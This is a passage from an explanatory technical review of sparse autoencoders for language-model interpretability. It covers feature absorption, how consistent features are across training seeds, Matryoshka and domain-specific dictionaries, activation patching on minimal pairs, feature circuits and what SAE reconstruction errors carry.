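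A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### New features and finer versions of old ones

Bussmann and Leask studied what the extra features in a larger SAE contain by copying them into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They added features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. Adding a feature should improve the reconstruction if the small SAE lacks the information it holds, and make it worse if the small SAE already covers that information, because the information is then counted twice.

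They classed a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the small SAE.

| Feature in the larger SAE | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
|---|---|---|
| New | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing feature | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 new features reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure", and the closest feature in the small SAE is for words like "suggest" and "report". When the "make sure" feature was active, the small SAE's error rose by 0.589 and the larger SAE's by 0.293. So if only one of two prompts contains "make sure", the small SAE is likely to leave more of the difference between them in its error.

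Bussmann and Leask put the share of new features at about 35%, though the counts in the table give 43%. The exact figure means little because it depends on a cutoff they chose somewhat arbitrarily. A later paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), uses a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

Almost a third of the "similar" features also improved the reconstruction, so the similar features shouldn't all be treated as duplicates. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to an existing one still has 51% of its squared length perpendicular to it. That perpendicular part may be what distinguishes two closely related prompts.

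Larger dictionaries leave less of the activation in the reconstruction error, which is the best argument for size. Across eight GPT-2 SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44. But the improvement shrinks as dictionaries grow, and the last doubling reduced the error by only 6%.

### Absorption

A specific feature can also encode part of what a general feature would otherwise encode. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a model represents "snake" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, s for starting with S and n for everything specific to snakes. An SAE can encode this sum in two ways.

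| | "Starts with S" feature | "Snake" feature | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | strength 1, direction s | strength 1, direction n | 2λ |
| Absorption | inactive | strength √2, direction (s + n)/√2 | 1.41λ |

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty, as merging did in the 1987 example. Absorption has no drawback for the SAE here, because "snake" always starts with S, so the SAE never has to reconstruct n without s.

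The "starts with S" feature still has to be active on other words. An encoder with weights s − n achieves this. A word that contains s but not n scores 1, and "snake" scores 1 − 1 = 0.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features and a four-feature SAE. When the artificial features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one was inactive whenever the specific one was present, and the direction of its feature for the specific one became the sum of both features' directions.

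They also found it in a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to represent words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", while a feature for the word "short" was active. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to a probe for the letter. But its activation was about five times as strong as the general feature's usually is, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once they subtracted the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

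Absorption can create a false difference between two words or hide a real one. Suppose "snake" has its own feature but "snail" doesn't. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "snake" and active on "snail", which suggests that they begin with different letters. If an analyst compares "snake" with "lizard" instead, the feature is inactive on both, so the difference in their first letters doesn't show up. The code still contains the letter, since the snake feature contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1 along s. An analyst can recover it by measuring the reconstruction along s, but only if they already know to look for it.

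In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature was active on "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone using the larger SAE to compare "Lily laughed" with "Tom laughed" could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent the difference in gender.

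Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. They probably undercount it, because their measure includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaces it. Their tests on language models cover only the first letters of words, so they don't show how common absorption is for grammar or meaning.

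### Features made of other features

A larger dictionary also has room for more merged features like the one for 1987. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a small SAE has one feature per colour and one per shape, while a larger SAE has nine merged features, such as "blue square".

Splitting "blue" by shape makes it harder to find a single feature for colour. Suppose half the objects in a dataset are blue and half are red, with all three shapes equally common. In the small SAE, the "blue" feature separates the colours perfectly. In the larger one, "blue square" is active on only a third of the blue objects, so on its own it classifies at most 67% of the objects correctly. The larger SAE still encodes colour fully, but the analyst needs three features to recover it.

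Leask and colleagues tried to undo such merging by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. If mₖ are the directions in the second dictionary, each direction in the first is approximately

dᵢ ≈ c + Σₖ gᵢₖ mₖ

where c is a constant vector and gᵢₖ is the strength of component k in feature i. They applied this to a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features and used a second dictionary of 2,304 components, about four of them active per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein had components for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

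This could help to explain a difference between two prompts. If one activates feature i and the other feature j, then

dᵢ − dⱼ ≈ Σₖ (gᵢₖ − gⱼₖ) mₖ

Components that are equally strong in both features cancel. For Einstein and another famous scientist, the fame and science components would largely drop out, making the rest easier to see.

But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The difference between two similar features could well be in the other 45%. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model descriptions of a feature's components and asked it to pick the right feature from five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random features, though, so the test didn't require the model to tell Einstein from another physicist.

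They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

### Training the same SAE twice

Even at a fixed dictionary size, the features an SAE learns depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

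SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine of the Pythia SAEs, and about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

The overlap fell as the dictionary size or the number of active features increased, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found an overlap above 90% for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. The 30% figure therefore doesn't apply to SAEs in general. But very wide dictionaries look risky for comparing prompts, because the overlap is lower and their features respond less reliably to new examples.

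Rarely active features were the least likely to be shared. Some unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted fairly accurately where it would be active. Its closest match in the other SAE had a vague description about characters inside longer words.

A feature that other training runs don't reproduce can still be good evidence that the model represents a distinction. An SAE computes its features from the activation alone, so if a feature reliably separates new minimal pairs, the activation must contain something that differs between the two inputs. Another training run may divide the same information among other features or leave it in the reconstruction error, so failing to find a separating feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the distinction.

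Agreement between two SAEs is most informative when they started from different seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, so those SAEs may look more consistent than SAEs with different seeds would.

### Which features disagree most

A simple count of shared features gives a rare feature as much weight as one that does a large part of the reconstruction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, instead weight each feature by its energy, the average of its squared strength over a set of texts. They measure the mismatch between feature j in one SAE and feature k in another by

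cost(j, k) = 2 (1 − E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²]))

where E is an average over tokens. The cost is 0 if the two strengths are always proportional and 2 if the features are never active together. The method then looks for a cheap way to assign all the energy of one SAE to features in the other, with a penalty that spreads the assignments out. The total cost measures how much the SAEs disagree, and it can be divided exactly among the individual features.

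Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 features on GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and a small model trained on children's stories. For each of the six combinations of model and dictionary size, they trained five SAEs on the same data with different seeds. They then sorted the features by energy.

| Group of features | Share of energy | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Highest energy | about 50% | 16–29% |
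| Lowest energy | about 10% | 28–40% |

Per unit of energy, features in the lowest group account for at least about five times as much disagreement as those in the highest. The ranges cover the six combinations of model and size, and the study reports no confidence intervals for them. The SAEs are far smaller than those of Templeton and colleagues.

High disagreement doesn't always mean that a feature is missing from the other SAE. Suppose a feature splits into four parts with equal energy that are never active together. The formula gives 2(1 − √¼) = 1 between the original and each part, half the maximum, even though together they contain everything the original did. Overlap can also be lopsided. In one case, nearly 99% of the energy of a feature for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a single feature in another SAE, but made up only 55% of the second feature's energy.

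A feature with low energy can still activate strongly on a particular prompt. A feature with a strength of 10 on one token in 10,000 has the same energy, 0.01, as a feature with a strength of 0.1 on every token, but the rare one could easily be the strongest feature on a prompt where it activates. The study therefore doesn't show that the weak features on a given prompt are unreliable. But many separating features are probably rare, weak or both, which would put them in the group that varies most between seeds.

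A sensible check is to repeat the search for separating features in SAEs trained with different seeds, and see whether each SAE has a feature, or small group of features, that separates new pairs equally well. Requiring the same feature to reappear would rule out distinctions that the SAEs capture but divide among their features differently.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is meant to keep general features intact while adding specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It has to reconstruct each activation five times, using only its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 or 30,720 features, or all of them. The main part of the loss is the sum of the five errors:

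L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features.

Suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the first group and the "snake" feature is in the last. If the general feature did not activate on "snake", the four smaller reconstructions would all lack the s direction, and each squared error would be larger by 1. These larger errors push training toward keeping the general feature active on "snake".

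Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, with an average of 40 active features in each.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of features per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. Most scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs' scores often got worse.

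Reconstruction is slightly worse, with 7% more unexplained variance, which could matter for fine distinctions. The training loss may also favour broad features over narrow ones, because a feature in the first group can reduce all five reconstruction errors while one in the last group can reduce only one, and both compete to be among the limited number of active features.

Bussmann and colleagues didn't test Matryoshka SAEs on minimal pairs. Hardy and Padó applied them to the minimal pairs in BLiMP, but didn't compare them with ordinary SAEs for the same models. So it's still unknown whether the nested design makes small differences easier to find. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nothing in the design guarantees the same features in every training run, so it doesn't necessarily solve the seed problem either.

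### SAEs for a narrow domain

Instead of a huge general dictionary, researchers can train a smaller one on text where the relevant concepts are common. If a physics term appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of physics text, the frequency rule suggests that about a million features would be enough instead of a billion.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general SAE for Google's Gemma 2B that had 16,384 features. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of similar passages in a large collection of web text, then trained the SAE further on those passages. At the same sparsity, Gemma predicted physics text better with this SAE's reconstructions than with those of an SAE trained further on the whole collection. The physics SAE's features also covered more of the rare physics words.

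Muhamed and colleagues also tested a loss that gives more weight to poorly reconstructed examples:

L_tilted = (1/t) ln( average of e^(t × loss) )

When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is about 2.86. A rare concept that the SAE reconstructs badly therefore has more influence on training. The resulting features cover more concepts but give less precise control over each one.

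Another test used specialised SAEs to correct a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. Removing gender-related features raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by 12.5% more with specialised SAEs than with general ones.

The SAE experiments on Gemma took less than 12 hours on four GPUs, which is little compute compared with training a dictionary of a billion features. But the analyst has to choose the domain in advance, and the choice of training text matters. When Muhamed and colleagues selected passages by matching keywords, the SAE did much worse on physics instructions than on physics papers. Repeated training on the original physics sample also helped the SAE on the papers but hurt it on the instructions.

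Their tests on physics, toxic text and biographies don't use minimal pairs. The biographies come closest, since the task requires separating gender from profession, but real biographies of professors and nurses differ in many other ways. A direct test would change only "he" to "she" in a biography and check whether the specialised SAE separates the two versions better than the general one.

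## Does swapping the separating features change the model's answer, and what does the error carry?

Even if a specialised SAE separated the "he" and "she" versions of a biography perfectly, the model might not use those features when it predicts the next word. To find out, researchers copy feature values from one prompt into the other and check whether the answer changes. They can test the reconstruction error the same way, although it doesn't appear in any list of features.

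### Patching one prompt with values from the other

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on prompt A, replaces one internal value with the value from prompt B, and lets the model finish its computation. If A is "The teacher" and B is "The teachers", a natural measure is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is":

m = log P(are) − log P(is) = logit(are) − logit(is)

The two expressions are equal because each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) defines the indirect effect of a component as m after patching minus m before.

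Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and patching one feature raises it from −3 to −1. The model still prefers "is", but the feature accounts for 2 of the 5 points that separate the prompts. Counting only changed answers would miss this effect.

If each word is one token, replacing the whole activation vector at "teacher" in any layer raises m all the way to 2. The only other token, "The", is the same in both prompts, so from that layer on the model does exactly what it does on B. In a longer prompt such as "The teacher near the cars", patching only the last token can have a smaller effect, because later layers may still use information from the original subject's token.

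Running the model once for every feature takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching:

effect of feature i ≈ (f_B,i − f_A,i) × (slope of m along dᵢ)

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. The features that change most between two prompts may not be the ones that change the answer. For example, a feature that changes by 3 has an estimated effect of 0.03 if the slope is 0.01, while a feature that changes by 0.4 has an estimated effect of 0.4 if the slope is 1. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low. Averaging the slope over ten points between the feature's two values improved the estimate there.

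### Why the parts need not add up to the whole

The difference identity splits a patch of the whole activation vector into two parts:

x_B − x_A = u + v, where u = W_dec (f_B − f_A) and v = e_B − e_A

Let g(x) be the value of m when the model continues from activation x. The researcher can now measure three effects:

- features only: F = g(x_A + u) − g(x_A)
- error only: E = g(x_A + v) − g(x_A)
- both: T = g(x_B) − g(x_A)

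F and E may not add up to T, because the later layers contain nonlinear steps and the model rescales its final activation before computing the logits. They would always add up to T if g were a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant.

Suppose a later neuron outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. Swapping the features raises its input from 0 to 0.8, and swapping the error raises it from 0 to 0.6. Neither swap alone changes the output, but together they raise the input to 1.4 and the output to 0.4. If the neuron instead output its input up to a maximum of 1, the separate effects would be 0.8 and 0.6, but the joint effect would be only 1.

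The order of the swaps therefore matters. In the first case, swapping the error has no effect before the features are swapped and an effect of 0.4 afterwards. Averaging over both orders gives the features and the error 0.2 each, which adds up to the total. Attribution patching can't detect when the real effects fail to add up, because it treats the model as linear around x_A and so its estimates always add up.

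The measured effect of removing a feature also depends on the baseline. If a researcher removes a feature from the SAE's reconstruction and compares the result with the original activation, the difference reflects the missing reconstruction error as well as the missing feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the reconstruction with and without the feature. Keeping the original error in both versions also works.

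Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the combined effect of features differs from the sum of their separate effects. They took the 16 strongest features on each prompt, removed many different subsets and kept everything else fixed, including the error. They fitted a model in which each feature always has the same effect, and calculated how much of the variation in the output it failed to explain. Some variation remained unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour.

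The best additive fit often left little variation unexplained. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median unexplained share was about 2%. It rose to 12% when the 16 features were replaced with random mixtures that had the same total, so SAE features combine more simply than arbitrary directions in the same space. But even a substantial interaction can produce a small percentage. If two features each raise m by 1 alone and by 3 together, the best additive fit leaves only about 5% of the variation unexplained, although the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects.

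The additive model worked much worse for steering. In tests that added combinations of 16 published feature directions to Llama 3.1 8B, the additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained on a set of exam-style questions. Including a term for every pair of features reduced this to 39%. The first experiment kept the error fixed, so it doesn't show how strongly features and error interact.

### How many features change one name?

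Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested how well a few features can change one fact about a prompt. They ran GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two names comes first.

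An SAE might represent these attributes in an unexpected but equally useful way, so they needed a fair standard of comparison. They built a supervised dictionary directly from the known attributes. Its direction for Mary as the indirect object is

u(Mary) = (average x over prompts where Mary is the indirect object) − (average x over all prompts)

To change Mary to Anna, the edit adds u(Anna) − u(Mary) to the activation. It succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does when the real activation from the Anna prompt is patched in. The edit is applied to whole groups of attention heads that earlier research had linked to this task, because single heads have weaker effects.

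For an SAE, they looked for at most k features to remove or add so that the edited activation came as close as possible to the real one from prompt B. That means minimising the length of

x_A − Σ f_A,i dᵢ + Σ f_B,j dⱼ − x_B

where the first sum covers the removed features and the second the added ones. With k = 2, the edit removes one feature and adds one, just as the supervised edit does.

When trained on sentences from the task, SAEs of the oldest type, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Allowing more than two features helped only slightly, so the name being spread over three or four features doesn't fully explain the gap. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and TopK SAEs both came close to the supervised dictionary with k = 2.

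An edit could also succeed by replacing almost all of the reconstruction. For example, an SAE could have one feature for every combination of the two names and their order, which would take about 100,000 features. Swapping one of these features for another could make any edit, even though the SAE wouldn't separate the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, and the TopK SAEs did well on this measure too.

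The conditions were favourable because the successful SAEs had been trained only on sentences from this task, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active features per activation, the same as the number of attributes. ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse than those trained on the task. That fits the poor results of Delisle and Tan's five-feature swaps on the same task, which also used general SAEs. The best results also came from choosing whichever features suited each edit. Choosing features by how well they matched a particular name worked somewhat less well.

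The number of features can be far larger when one set has to work for many prompts. Hoang and colleagues used a standard procedure to find features in Gemma 2 2B that change a city's country without changing its language or continent. For example, copying these features' values from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model answer "Japan". The procedure selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the SAE. But that set has to cover every city in the data, and most of its features would be zero on both prompts in any one pair.

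Some patching experiments measure something other than the model's answer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) patches in the strongest features for a relation between words and measures the effect on a probe's classification, so it doesn't claim that these features affect the words the model predicts.

### A feature can mark a context without controlling it

Researchers often check a feature's label by adding the feature's direction to the activation at a single strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show how this check can mislead. They varied the strength, steered several features together and compared the results with random directions.

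They started with features that separated a model's answers about itself from other text. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B open-ended questions about itself, it often used words like "consciousness" and "existence". They ranked each feature by how much more active it was on these answers than on other answers and on texts such as recipes. One of the highest-ranking features was active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer".

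If the feature controlled disclaimers, suppressing it should make them rarer and amplifying it should not. The steering test used eight questions about the model's identity, with 12 answers to each. The steering coefficient is the length of the added vector. The model's own activation vectors averaged about 1,577 in length on the main prompts.

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
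| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Only the top half of the table fits the label. At a steering strength of +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead of denying that it had thoughts. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength passed a test for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering, so some of the fall may reflect general damage to the text.

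Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B their clearest case. At −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as normal. They say that the new voice replaced the disclaimer, but the 61% of answers that still had a disclaimer also used the "we" voice. The label predicts that suppressing the feature will reduce disclaimers, so the Gemma result shows that the label leaves out a large effect, not that it is simply wrong.

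Such switches may be uncommon. A screen of all fifty top-ranked Qwen features, using a rule fixed in advance, found no other switch with coherent text. The rule also excluded the original disclaimer feature, because its steered text was too unlikely under the normal model.

Their experiment with three features is more relevant to testing separating features one at a time. All three had labels related to philosophy or the model's nature, and suppressing any one of them at −500 did not disrupt recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all three together could produce text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the content. By a strict test, these codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about equally. Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined push, produced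 no such codes in 360 outputs, although they damaged the text in other ways. So a feature can look unnecessary because others compensate for its removal, and its label may not indicate what the group does.

Steering at these strengths is a much cruder change than swapping values within a minimal pair, but the effects of smaller interventions can also vary between contexts. When Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from many different prompts, the resulting changes in the logits rarely followed a single direction. This variation can be correct behavior, since a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word should promote a different word in each prompt. Because of it, though, one successful swap can't establish what a feature will do elsewhere. The interventions in LinguaLens and on BLiMP had similarly uneven effects.

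### Tracing agreement through the whole model

A swap at one layer can miss features at other layers that affect the answer. Marks and colleagues therefore looked for all the features involved in subject-verb agreement, using prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They used separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

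They treated each feature at each token position as a node in a network, and each reconstruction error as another node. They estimated every node's indirect effect from gradients and kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold. The result is a sparse feature circuit. To test a circuit C, they set every other node to its average value over the dataset and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

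where m(M) is the score of the full model and m(∅) the score with every node at its average. A circuit that does as well as the full model has a faithfulness of 1.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a feature circuit that explains most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

A small part of the SAE code, together with some errors, is enough for most of the agreement task. But the comparison with neurons isn't quite fair, since one error node is a whole vector. The test also leaves out the first third of the circuit, because nodes there mostly respond to specific words and the test prompts used different words.

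Marks and colleagues inspected smaller circuits for prompts like "The girl that the teacher sees", which the model might continue with "has". Some features detect whether "girl" is singular or plural. Others detect where the clause "that the teacher sees" begins and ends, and help to carry the number of "girl" to the clause's last word, where other features promote singular or plural verbs. Gemma also has features that track a noun phrase's number until the phrase ends. These circuits contain 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, but their faithfulness is only 0.21, which means they account for about a fifth of the models' performance.

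Removing a few of the most important nodes eliminated the models' performance, even with every error left in place, so the features in those nodes were necessary for the task. Tests without the errors showed that those features may not have been sufficient.

### What happens without the errors

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell severely, and adding more features couldn't fully restore it. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which estimates the effects by a different method, reports consistent results.

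Even a small error can hold the whole difference between two similar prompts, as the weak features did in the earlier four-feature example. Errors are usually measured by their share of the variance in the activations, which is 1% to 15% for Pythia in the 2024 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

The damage alone doesn't prove that the errors distinguish singular from plural, because replacing an error with its average removes everything specific to the prompt and may produce an activation unlike any the later layers normally receive. Swapping the error between the two prompts is a better test because it shows whether the model moves towards the other verb.

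*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, comes closest to this test. It examines subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B with prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate". At the two most important token positions, the effects of swapping residual-stream errors closely matched the gradient-based estimates. A contributor notes in the comments that patching the error raised the score of the other verb form, as one would expect if the error contained information about the subject's number.

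The information in the error may soon appear in features. At the last word of the clause, attention brings in whether the subject is singular or plural at layer 16. The most influential error, at layer 17, strongly affects a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. After that layer, the errors have much less influence. When the researchers removed the errors, performance collapsed, but restoring a narrow group of later features repaired it completely. The errors therefore seem to affect the answer largely through those features, and an analyst who found no feature for a distinction at layer 17 might find one a layer later.

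One possible explanation is that the model spreads a feature over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of it. The researchers couldn't confirm this. They also trained probes on the errors to test whether the errors contain combinations of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive. They describe all their findings as preliminary.

They also found that extreme values on some prompts can inflate average faithfulness. If the full model scores 0.5 on a prompt and the fully averaged model 0.4, a circuit that scores 0.9 has a faithfulness of 5. To avoid such cases, they kept only the prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, which left 16,433 of 50,538. The average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes then fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.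 They selected their nodes differently from Marks and colleagues, so the original figures may be less inflated.

Makelov and colleagues tested the error from the other side, by asking whether it could do the task without the features. They replaced each activation with the average activation plus the error:

x → average x + (x − x̂)

If the error holds nothing useful, adding it to the average should not improve the model's answer. Suppose the correct name's logit is normally 3.3 higher than the wrong name's, but only 0.3 higher with the average alone. If adding the error raises the gap to 1.8, it recovers 1.5 of the 3.0 lost, or half.

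SAEs trained on the task sentences did well on this test, so their errors contained little that the model could use to choose the name. SAEs trained on ordinary web text, the kind most analysts use, did poorly. Their errors may therefore contain much of the information the model uses to choose between two names, even though the prompts follow a simple template.

None of these studies reports both the feature effect F and the error effect E for the same minimal pairs. Measuring both would take only four runs per pair: one on each original prompt, one with the features swapped, and one with the error swapped.

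### What kind of information is in the error?

Suppose a plural subject adds 0.5 to the activation along some direction and a singular subject subtracts 0.5. If an SAE has no feature for this direction, the same ±0.5 remains in its error, so a weighted sum of the activation's entries can predict that part of the error exactly.

A selection cutoff produces a different error pattern. Suppose the SAE has the right feature but sets it to zero below a threshold of 1. An activation with 0.8 along the feature's direction leaves an error of 0.8, while one with 1.5 leaves none. As the activation along that direction grows, the error rises and then drops to zero, so no straight line predicts it.

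*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured how much of the error can be predicted linearly from the activation in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map fitted on 150,000 tokens and tested on another 97,000 explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, which the paper summarises as about half. Much of the error therefore seems to consist of directions that the SAE consistently fails to learn.

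The length of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear fit usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. But the length is of little use for comparing prompts, because two prompts can have errors that differ only in direction, such as (3, 0.2) and (3, −0.2).

Larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error, but in the middle layers the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was kept the same. If this continues, making the dictionary larger will recover some missing distinctions but never all of them. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well and learned less interpretable features. Both parts made the model's predictions worse in proportion to their size.

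These percentages are averages over ordinary text, so a linear map could predict most of the error and still miss the small part that differs between two prompts. To measure that part for a minimal pair, a researcher would have to apply the same analysis to e_B − e_A.

How harmful an SAE's error appears depends on what it is compared with. Engels and colleagues recount that Gurnee (2024) replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with random changes of the same length. The SAE's errors damaged the model's predictions more, which suggested that SAEs were missing something especially important. Two follow-up studies that year, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, instead compared the errors with the effect of moving each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared.

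The error may still matter despite the follow-up results. Models may respond only weakly to most random directions, because real text hardly ever moves their activations in those directions. If an SAE's error disrupts the output as much as moving the activations the same distance from one real text toward another, it can easily be large enough to affect which of two similar prompts the model's answer fits.

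Some of the error may be dispensable, though. *ScopeSAE* (2026) introduces an SAE whose reconstructions let the model predict text better than its original activations did. The paper attributes this to the SAE removing part of the activation unrelated to the prediction. Adding back the prediction-related part of the error lowered the model's prediction loss by a further 0.111, so even this SAE had discarded something useful. The size of its error alone wouldn't have shown how much.

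Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the unpredictable part of the error. Searching for better feature strengths for each activation, instead of using the encoder's, reduced it only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced it more, so some of what one SAE misses is already in the features of an earlier one. Similarly, the plural information in Gemma's error at layer 17 reappears in a feature at layer 18.
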